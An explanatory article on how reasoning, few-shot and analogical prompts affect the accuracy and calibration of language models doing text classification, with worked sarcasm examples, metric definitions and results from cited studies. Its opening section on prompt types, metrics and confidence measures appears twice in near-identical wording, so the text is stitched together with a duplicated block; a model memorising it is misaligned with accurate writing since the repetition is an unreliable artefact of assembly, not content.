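# Reasoning and analogy prompts in language-model classification: effects on accuracy, calibration and faithfulness

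## What are these prompts, and how are accuracy and calibration measured?

Text classification means sorting text into a fixed set of categories. Examples include labelling a news story by topic, a film review as positive or negative, or a message to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Developers used to train a separate program for each task on thousands of labelled examples. A large language model, a program that estimates what text is likely to come next, can do the same job from a written instruction (the prompt) with no further training.

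A prompt can ask the model for the category directly, ask it to reason first, supply worked examples, or tell it to come up with its own examples. The choice affects both whether the category is right (accuracy) and how far the accompanying confidence figure can be trusted (calibration). One can improve while the other gets worse, so each needs its own measure.

### Four prompts for one text

Take a short post and the question of whether it is sarcastic. Under direct answering, the prompt rules out any reasoning before the label:

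> Text: "Brilliant, the train is late again. Another forty minutes with this lovely bench."
> Label the text as sarcastic or not sarcastic. Reply with the label and nothing else.

A chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. To get one, it is enough to change the last sentence:

> Text: "Brilliant, the train is late again. Another forty minutes with this lovely bench."
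> Label the text as sarcastic or not sarcastic. Let's think step by step, then give the label on the last line.

The model might then write that people do not welcome late trains and that a platform bench is not a treat, so the praise is insincere and the label is "sarcastic". *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which compares reasoning strategies on five classification datasets, builds its prompts this way, adding the "step by step" sentence to a shared template.

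Few-shot prompting puts labelled examples in front of the item:

> Text: "My phone died just as the map loaded. Perfect timing." Label: sarcastic
> Text: "The new timetable saves me ten minutes every morning." Label: not sarcastic
> Text: "Brilliant, the train is late again. Another forty minutes with this lovely bench." Label:

Here the model still answers at once, by continuing the pattern. (The examples can also contain reasoning, in which case the model tends to imitate that too, and the prompt is few-shot and chain-of-thought at the same time.)

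Analogical prompting asks the model to produce the examples. The wording below adapts an instruction that Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, wrote for mathematics and programming problems:

> Text: "Brilliant, the train is late again. Another forty minutes with this lovely bench."
> Recall three short texts that are relevant to this one and distinct from each other. For each, decide whether it is sarcastic and explain why. Then label the text above.

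A person chose the example labels in the few-shot prompt, whereas the model generates them in the analogical prompt and nobody has checked them. The recalled cases are technically also a chain of thought, since they come between the text and its label.

### Why words before the label can change it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The probability of each token depends on everything before it, including what the model itself has just written. Call the text with its instruction $x$, the label $y$ and the reasoning $z$. A direct answer is a draw from $p(y \mid x)$. With a chain of thought the model first writes the reasoning token by token and then draws the label given both:

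$$z_i \sim p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z)$$

The model's parameters are the same in both cases. Only the text in front of the label differs.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the direct prompt gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.55. Once the model has written that a platform bench is no treat, that probability might be 0.97. But the model could just as well have begun with the remark that the writer seems glad of a rest, and after that remark the probability might be 0.10. Over all the chains that the model could write, the chance of a label is

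$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

and nothing in this sum guarantees that it lies closer to the truth than the direct $p(y \mid x)$ did. Reasoning helps if the chains that the model tends to write bring out what matters for the label. It hurts if they bring in something else. Whether a given $z$ reports what in fact produced the label is a different question again, which measures of accuracy and calibration cannot answer.

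Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They inserted a few sentences of working between each question and its answer in few-shot prompts for mathematical word problems. On GSM8K, a set of such problems, this more than doubled the share that the largest models solved, while small models gained nothing. When the model wrote its working after the answer, or wrote a row of dots instead of working, it did about as well as with no working. So on those problems the gain depended on meaningful words coming before the answer.

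Two months later, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed sampling many chains for the same question and taking the most common final answer, a method it named self-consistency. With 40 chains per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B model on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. In effect, this majority vote estimates which label has the largest sum over $z$.

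Reasoning prompts can also work without examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) wrote "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model reason, and then used a second prompt to extract the answer. With this method, the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. It fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge that is closer in form to classification. The early reputation of these methods rests mostly on arithmetic, and those results may not carry over to tasks such as detecting sarcasm.

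### Prompted and built-in reasoning

All of this concerns ordinary models that reason because they are prompted to. A reasoning model, by contrast, writes a long chain of thought by default because its developers trained it to, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Their chains can run to thousands of steps and often include passages where the model reviews its own work. Guo, Zhang and Qin allow 512 tokens per call for ordinary prompted reasoning and up to 2,048 for long reasoning.

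An experiment on the effect of reasoning should compare the same model with and without it. For an ordinary model, the experimenter leaves out the instruction to reason. For reasoning models, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study of safety and hallucination detection, insert an empty reasoning section at the start of the output, so that the model goes straight to the label. This comparison is fair in that both conditions use the same parameters, but a model trained to reason at length may be unusually weak when it cannot, which would make the benefit of reasoning look larger than it is.

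Comparing a reasoning model with a different model isolates the effect of reasoning less well, because the two differ in many other ways. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared five models marketed as reasoning models with six chat models. They prompted every model for a chain of thought on all but one of their question sets, so a difference between the two groups on those sets reflects how developers trained the models rather than whether the models wrote out their reasoning.

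### Scoring the label

Accuracy is the share of a model's labels that are correct. It is misleading when one class is rare. If 20 posts in 100 are sarcastic and a model labels every post "not sarcastic", its accuracy is 80% even though it has identified none of the sarcastic posts.

Macro-F1 exposes this. For each class, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

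$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The model that always answers "not sarcastic" has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 for that class, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 for "sarcastic" is 0. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, here 0.44, so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

The same gap appears in real results, though it is smaller. Guo, Zhang and Qin tested Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model on iSarcasmEval, a set of tweets that their own writers labelled as sarcastic or not. With direct answering, the model reached 77.5% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 62.1. Accuracy alone would make the model seem much better at detecting sarcasm than it is.

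### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in several ways, which can give different figures for the same answer.

Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the label's token. Chegini and colleagues append the opening of a formatted answer to the prompt, up to the point where the label must follow, and read the model's scores for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. They rescale the two scores to add up to 1. When reasoning is switched on, they let the model finish its chain of reasoning before taking the same measurement. When labels span several tokens, the first token may not distinguish them, as with "card_arrived" and "card_declined", two labels for a bank's customer messages. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, arrange such labels as a branching tree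 and run the model several times to calculate the probability of each full path. These methods require access to the probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

Verbalised confidence needs only the model's text output, because the prompt asks for both a label and the probability that it is right. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes work that fine-tuned GPT-3 to state figures such as "61%", but a plain request also works. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of request. One shows the model its own answer in a fresh session and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. Another asks for several guesses with a probability for each. With the plain request, the stated figures fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, similar to how people express confidence. *A Survey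 on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites conflicting findings on whether stated figures or token probabilities are more accurate.

Sample agreement comes from running the same prompt several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer in question and $\hat{Y}_1, \dots, \hat{Y}_M$ are the answers from $M$ runs, Xiong and colleagues compute

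$$C = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Eight matches in ten runs give 0.8. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that agreement among sampled chains rose and fell with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it as an estimate of uncertainty. The cost is $M$ runs where one would have produced a label.

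When a model writes a chain of thought before answering, the token probability of its answer and the agreement among sampled answers measure different things, which I think is easy to miss.

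## What are these prompts, and how are accuracy and calibration measured?

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as sorting news stories by topic, film reviews into positive and negative, or messages to a chatbot into safe and unsafe. Developers used to train a separate program for each task on thousands of labelled examples. A large language model, a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, can classify text from a written instruction (the prompt) with no further training.

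A prompt can ask for the category straight away, ask for some reasoning first, supply worked examples, or tell the model to come up with its own examples. The choice affects whether the category is right (accuracy) and how far one can trust the confidence figure that comes with it (calibration). One can improve while the other gets worse, so each needs its own measure.

### Four prompts for one text

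Take a short post and the question of whether it is sarcastic. Under direct answering, the prompt rules out any reasoning before the label:

> Text: "Brilliant, the train is late again. Another forty minutes with this lovely bench."
> Label the text as sarcastic or not sarcastic. Reply with the label and nothing else.

A chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. To get one, it is enough to change the last sentence:

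> Text: "Brilliant, the train is late again. Another forty minutes with this lovely bench."
> Label the text as sarcastic or not sarcastic. Let's think step by step, then give the label on the last line.

The model might then write that people do not welcome late trains or enjoy sitting on a platform bench, so the praise is insincere and the label is "sarcastic". *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which compares reasoning strategies on five classification datasets, uses similar prompts, adding the "step by step" sentence to one shared template.

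Few-shot prompting puts labelled examples in front of the item:

> Text: "My phone died just as the map loaded. Perfect timing." Label: sarcastic
> Text: "The new timetable saves me ten minutes every morning." Label: not sarcastic
> Text: "Brilliant, the train is late again. Another forty minutes with this lovely bench." Label:

Here the model still answers at once, by continuing the pattern. (The examples can also contain reasoning, in which case the model tends to imitate that too, and the prompt is few-shot and chain-of-thought at the same time.)

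Analogical prompting asks the model to produce the examples. The wording below adapts an instruction that Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, wrote for problem-solving tasks such as mathematics:

> Text: "Brilliant, the train is late again. Another forty minutes with this lovely bench."
> Recall three short texts that resemble this one but differ from each other. For each, decide whether it is sarcastic and explain why. Then label the text above.

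A person chose the example labels in the few-shot prompt, but the model generates them in the analogical prompt, and nobody has checked them. The recalled cases are technically also a chain of thought, since the model writes them after reading the text and before labeling it.

### Why words before the label can change it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The probability of each token depends on everything before it, including what the model itself has just written. Call the text with its instruction $x$, the label $y$ and the reasoning $z$. A direct answer is a draw from $p(y \mid x)$. With a chain of thought the model first writes the reasoning token by token and then draws the label given both:

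$$z_i \sim p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z)$$

The model's parameters are the same in both cases. Only the text in front of the label differs.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the direct prompt gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.55. Once the model has written that a platform bench is no treat, that probability might be 0.97. But the model could also have begun with the remark that the writer seems glad of a rest, and after that remark the probability might be 0.10. Over all the chains that the model could write, the chance of a label is

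$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

and nothing in this sum guarantees that it lies closer to the truth than the direct $p(y \mid x)$ did. Reasoning helps if the chains that the model tends to write bring out what matters for the label. It hurts if they bring in something else. Whether a given $z$ reports what in fact produced the label is a different question again, which measures of accuracy and calibration cannot answer.

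Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They added a few sentences of working between each question and its answer in few-shot prompts for mathematical word problems. On GSM8K, a set of such problems, this more than doubled the share that the largest models solved, but small models gained nothing. When the model wrote its working after the answer, or wrote a row of dots instead, it did about as well as with no working. This bears on the formula above, because it shows that the gain on those problems depended on having meaningful words before the answer.

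Two months later, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed self-consistency, which samples many chains for the same question and takes the most common final answer. Sampling 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The majority vote is in effect a practical estimate of which answer has the largest sum over $z$.

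Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples are optional. They wrote "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model reason, and then used a second prompt to extract the answer. The accuracy of a version of GPT-3 rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge that is closer in form to classification, the same model fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. These methods first became known mostly for their results on arithmetic, and it is not obvious that classification tasks such as detecting sarcasm have much in common with it.

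### Prompted and built-in reasoning

All of this concerns ordinary models that reason because a prompt tells them to. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought by default because its developers trained it to, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Their chains can run to thousands of steps. Guo, Zhang and Qin allow 512 tokens per call for ordinary prompted reasoning and up to 2,048 for long chains of thought.

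An experiment on the effect of reasoning should compare the same model with and without it. For an ordinary model, the experimenter leaves out the instruction to reason. For reasoning models, *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study of safety and hallucination detection, inserts an empty reasoning section at the start of the output, so that the model goes straight to the label. The comparison is fair in that both conditions use the same parameters, but a model trained to reason at length may be unusually weak when it cannot, which would make the benefit of reasoning look larger than it is.

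Comparing a reasoning model with a different model isolates the effect of reasoning less well, because the two also differ in many other ways. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared five models marketed as reasoning models with six chat models. On all but one of their question sets, they prompted every model for a chain of thought. Differences between the two groups on those sets reflect training and the longer chains that come with it, and do not show what happens when a model writes no reasoning.

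### Scoring the label

Accuracy is the share of labels that are right. It is misleading when one class is rare. For example, if 20 of 100 posts are sarcastic and a model labels every post "not sarcastic", its accuracy is 80% even though it has found none of the sarcastic posts.

Macro-F1 exposes this. For each class, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

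$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The model that always answers "not sarcastic" has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 for that class, so its F1 there is 0.89. Its F1 for "sarcastic" is 0. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.44, so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

Real results show a smaller version of the same gap. Guo, Zhang and Qin tested Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model on iSarcasmEval, a set of tweets that their own writers labelled as sarcastic or not. Under direct answering, the model's accuracy was 77.5%, but its macro-F1 was only 62.1%. Accuracy alone makes the model look a good deal better at detecting sarcasm than it is.

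### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers obtain a language model's confidence in several ways, which can give different values for the same answer.

Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the label's token. Chegini and colleagues append the opening of a formatted answer to the prompt, stopping where the label must follow, and record the model's probabilities for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. They then rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1. When reasoning is switched on, they let the model finish its chain of reasoning before taking the same measurement. The first token may not be enough to identify a label that spans several tokens, because labels such as "card_arrived" and "card_declined" begin alike. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) arrange such labels as a tree and run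 the model several times to calculate the probability of each full path. These methods require access to the probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

Verbalised confidence needs only the model's text output, because the prompt asks for both a label and the probability that it is right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that fine-tuned GPT-3 to state figures such as "61%", but researchers can also ask a model for a figure without fine-tuning it. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of asking. One shows the model its own answer in a fresh session and asks how likely that answer is to be correct, and another asks for several guesses with a probability for each. When the prompt simply asked for an answer and a confidence figure, the figures fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually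 in multiples of five, much as when people state their confidence. It is not settled whether stated figures or token probabilities are more accurate, and *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites findings that favour each.

Sample agreement comes from running the same prompt several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer in question and $\hat{Y}_1, \dots, \hat{Y}_M$ are the answers from $M$ runs, Xiong and colleagues compute

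$$C = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Eight matches in ten runs give 0.8. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that agreement among sampled chains rose and fell with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it as an estimate of uncertainty. The price is $M$ runs where one would have produced a label.

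When a model writes a chain of thought before its label, token probability and sample agreement measure different things. Suppose the model classifies the post about the train ten times. Seven chains conclude that the post is sarcastic and three that it is not, and each run gives its own label a token probability of 0.98, because the chain has almost stated the label by then. Sample agreement for "sarcastic" is 0.7. The token probability is $p(y \mid x, z)$, which measures how well a label fits one particular chain $z$, while sample agreement also reflects the chance that another chain would have reached a different conclusion. Under direct answering there is no $z$, so repeated sampling mostly re-estimates the token probability.

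### Calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it, 80 should be correct. Formally, with predicted label $\hat{Y}$, true label $Y$ and confidence $\hat{P}$:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

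No dataset has enough answers at every exact value of $p$ to check this, so researchers group answers into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, averaged with weights for the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is now the number of bins, and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. The best possible score is zero.

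Suppose a model labels 20 posts. It gives ten of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and seven of those are right. It gives the other ten 0.6, and six are right. The gap is 0.2 in the upper bin and nothing in the lower one, so

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{10}{20} \times |0.7 - 0.9| + \tfrac{10}{20} \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.10$$

The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set. In the example, that is 0.75 minus 0.65, or 0.10. In their own data, the eleven models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. Michael and colleagues also put answers with a stated confidence of exactly 1 in a separate bin, which is sensible because the models give that value so often.

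### Telling right answers from wrong ones

If the model instead gave a confidence of 0.65 to each of the same 20 answers, 13 of which are right, all the answers would fall in one bin. The mean confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.65, so the ECE would be 0, a perfect score. But someone who wanted to pass the doubtful answers to a person couldn't use these confidences to pick them out, because they are all the same.

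AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.65 makes every pair a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The original confidences give 13 × 7 = 91 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs and the lower in 18, and 45 are ties, so the AUROC is (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.55. That is poor, but real values can be as low. To illustrate the gap between methods that use only a model's text and methods with access to its internal probabilities, Xiong and colleagues give AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.605 respectively.

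The Brier score takes in both properties. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it as a cross-check on ECE and credits it to a paper by Brier from 1950. In the form that suits this example it is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - o_i)^2$$

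Lower is better. The table adds a corrected version of the first model, with 0.9 turned down to 0.7.

| Confidence on the same 20 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for ten answers, 0.6 for ten | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.2450 |
| 0.65 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2275 |
| 0.7 for ten answers, 0.6 for ten | 0 | 0.55 | 0.2250 |

The constant model has a better Brier score than the original, as well as a better ECE, because the original's overconfidence worsens its Brier score more than its slight ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improves it. Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 removes the overconfidence without changing the AUROC, since the answers stay in the same order. Anyone with some labelled data can correct confidence that is consistently too high, but this kind of rescaling can't separate answers that have the same confidence.

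### Recall under a limit on false alarms

Some uses need a measure other than the average over all answers. In an example from Chegini and colleagues, a safety filter that wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages would block so many legitimate requests that people might stop using the service. An operator will want to fix the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, at 1% or less. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of unsafe messages that the filter still catches under that limit. To compute it, one ranks the messages by their score for "unsafe" and lowers the threshold for flagging as far as the limit allows.

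Suppose there are 950 safe messages and 50 unsafe ones, so a 1% limit on the false positive rate allows at most nine false alarms. The model gives a score of 0.99 to 45 of the unsafe messages and 30 of the safe ones, and 0.01 to everything else. With the usual threshold of 0.5, its accuracy is 96.5%. Its AUROC for separating unsafe messages from safe ones is 0.93. But recall at a 1% false positive rate is zero, because a threshold of 0.99 produces 30 false alarms and any higher threshold flags nothing.

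## Does step-by-step reasoning raise accuracy on classification tasks?

On most classification tasks, prompting a model to reason first changes accuracy by only a point or two, and lowers it about as often as it raises it. The large gains are in mathematics and formal logic. A few classification results show similarly large gains, around 20 points of macro-F1 on irony and sarcasm, but these come from small models that had a strong label bias (a tendency to favour one label whatever the input) when they answered directly.

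### Gains by type of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected published results and then ran their own tests. They searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and looked in those for experiments that ran the same model on the same dataset with and without reasoning. They found 110 such papers, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best one with reasoning and the best one without, which reduces the risk that a badly written direct prompt makes reasoning look better than it is. They excluded self-consistency and other methods that call the model several times, as well as models fine-tuned to reason, so the results concern prompted reasoning.

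Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across the other eleven categories, average performance was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Text classification, one of the eleven, covers topic, sentiment, hate speech and misinformation. The other ten include tasks as different as translation and commonsense questions, so the gain of 0.7 is only a rough guide to classification. Sprague and colleagues do not count it as a win for reasoning, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, and one could use the same computation to run several direct prompts and combine their answers.

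The survey's results are mixed on whether reasoning helps models judge the quality of a text. Reasoning produced large gains on one dataset of dialogue evaluations, though that dataset is proprietary, and none in the survey's essay-scoring studies.

For their own tests, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama, on 20 datasets. These are the average accuracies without worked examples in the prompt:

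| Type of task | Direct answering (%) | Prompted chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as short murder mysteries. Step-by-step reasoning still didn't help most of these newer models on CommonsenseQA, where Kojima and colleagues had found that it made GPT-3 less accurate. With reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.5% and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 74.9% to 68.5%.

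Much of the 4.2-point gain on knowledge questions comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether the question or the model's output contained an equals sign, a crude marker of mathematics. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. On the rest, direct answering and reasoning were almost equally accurate. This split is hard to use as a rule for when to reason, because it depends partly on output that is available only after the model has answered. Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when reasoning would help on questions without mathematics.

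They also studied why step-by-step reasoning helps with mathematics and logic. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and compared three ways of getting the answer from it: the model stated the answer at once, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a conventional program executed the plan. For many models and datasets, having a plan explained little of the gain. Working through it explained much more, and the conventional program did better still in most settings. So a chain of thought seems to help mainly by letting the model carry out a computation and keep track of intermediate results. Most classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, don't require this.

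Reasoning produced larger gains on some tasks outside mathematics that require combining several parts. In the murder mysteries, the culprit is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity, so the model must check each suspect for all three. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on them from 70.8% to 87.6%. A label under a content policy can likewise depend on several separate conditions, and reasoning may help more in such cases than with sentiment. The 20 datasets don't test this, because they include no moderation, topic or sentiment tasks.

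### Nine models on five classification datasets

Guo and colleagues ran *TextReasoningBench* between December 2025 and February 2026, using only text classification tasks. Its tables cover nine models (ten according to the abstract). They class GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B as small, and GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 as large.

Guo and colleagues call the labels in two of the five datasets objective: AG News (news stories sorted into four topics) and TREC-QC (questions sorted into six types by the kind of answer expected, such as a person, a place or a number). They call the labels in the other three subjective: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, positive or negative), SemEval-2018 Task 3 (tweets, ironic or not) and iSarcasmEval (tweets, sarcastic or not).

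The study compared seven strategies: direct answering, plain chain of thought, long chain of thought with a larger token budget, self-consistency, tree of thoughts, graph of thoughts and bagging of cues. Tree of thoughts explores several branches of reasoning and follows the most promising one. Graph of thoughts also allows branches to merge. Bagging of cues collects separate fragments of reasoning, each with its own tentative label, and combines the labels. The main experiments had no labelled examples in the prompt, and the reported design was five runs per setting with fairly high randomness.

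The next table shows the change in macro-F1 from direct answering to plain chain of thought, calculated from their results for the nine models.

| Dataset | Models that gained | Median change | Mean change | Mean without Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 7 of 9 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| TREC-QC (question type) | 4 of 9 | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 4 of 9 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
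| SemEval-2018 (irony) | 4 of 9 | −0.8 | +3.4 | −1.6 |
| iSarcasmEval (sarcasm) | 7 of 9 | +0.6 | +4.1 | −0.4 |

Macro-F1 rose in 26 of the 45 comparisons and fell in 19, but many of the changes are too small to be meaningful. The averages also don't show how much the models differed. On iSarcasmEval, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 53.7 to 60.6, and to just under 64 with the long chain of thought. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 62.1 to 52.2 on the same tweets, and from 82.9 to 71.5 on TREC-QC.

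On AG News, GPT-5.2 had its best macro-F1 without any reasoning, at 87.9, against 86.7 with a plain chain of thought. Self-consistency and the long chain of thought both came within 0.2 points of the score without reasoning, which varied by about 0.5 points between runs, and self-consistency was slightly ahead on accuracy. These two methods can fairly be called tied with direct prompting, though they cost several times as much to run.

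According to the abstract, large models typically gain 1% to 3% from plain chain of thought and self-consistency. The gains in the tables seem to be nearer the bottom of that range or below it. Averaged over the five large models and all the datasets, macro-F1 rose by 0.5 points with plain chain of thought, 1.0 with self-consistency and 1.9 with the long chain of thought.

These gains take a lot of tokens. Guo and colleagues report total tokens per run for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, averaged over the datasets. (The counts for Qwen3-8B under graph of thoughts and long chain of thought are estimates from their efficiency scores, which divide macro-F1 by tokens.)

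| Strategy | GPT-5.2: thousands of tokens | GPT-5.2: macro-F1 | Qwen3-8B: thousands of tokens | Qwen3-8B: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 82 | 87.3 | 72 | 65.8 |
| Plain chain of thought | 170 | 87.1 | 124 | 73.9 |
| Long chain of thought | 299 | 89.0 | about 280 | 78.3 |
| Self-consistency | 1,058 | 87.7 | 582 | 78.0 |
| Graph of thoughts | 1,467 | 88.7 | about 890 | 77.3 |
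| Tree of thoughts | 1,405 | 88.0 | 2,192 | 69.4 |

For GPT-5.2, the long chain of thought gave the best average with under four times the tokens of direct answering, while self-consistency used thirteen times as many and gained less than half a point. The elaborate methods are not worth the extra tokens for either model. They can also lower performance, as when tree of thoughts reduced GPT-4o-mini's score on AG News from 82.8 to 48.0.

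GPT-5.2's results for self-consistency, tree of thoughts and graph of thoughts may each come from a single run rather than five, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one method is more accurate than another. The reported standard deviation for all three methods is exactly 0.00 on every dataset. Five runs with that much randomness would hardly ever agree to the second decimal on five datasets, and GPT-5.2's results with plain chain of thought do vary between runs.

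### Subjective tasks or skewed defaults?

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more with subjective tasks because writing it out brings up implied meaning. In one of their examples, a model labelled the tweet "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" as not ironic when answering directly and as ironic after a chain of thought. Their explanation is sensible, and the mean gains on irony and sarcasm seem to support it.

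The rest of the table fits it less well. SST-2 also counts as subjective, but reasoning did not raise accuracy on it. The largest median gain was on news topic classification, an objective task. The high mean gains for irony and sarcasm depend on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which each gained about 20 points on both sets of tweets. Without those two models, both means are negative.

Those two models also started below the 50% expected from random guessing. Under direct answering, Gemma-3-4B labelled 28.6% of iSarcasmEval correctly and Qwen3-8B 32.1%. A model can only score this low on a two-way choice if it systematically prefers the wrong answer, so label bias is probably the cause.

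To check this, one needs to know how many tweets each model got right in each class. Guo and colleagues do not report that, but one can recover it from their scores. The F1 of a class equals twice its correct answers, divided by twice its correct answers plus all the errors that involve the class. With only two classes, every error involves both of them: a sarcastic tweet labelled "not sarcastic" is a miss for one class and a false alarm for the other. So accuracy $a$ and macro-F1 $m$ (both as fractions) together determine the correct answers in each class. As shares of the whole dataset, they are

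$$\frac{a - s}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a + s}{2}, \qquad \text{where } s = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1 - a}{1 - m}}$$

This assumes that the model always gave one of the two labels, and it is approximate for scores averaged over several runs.

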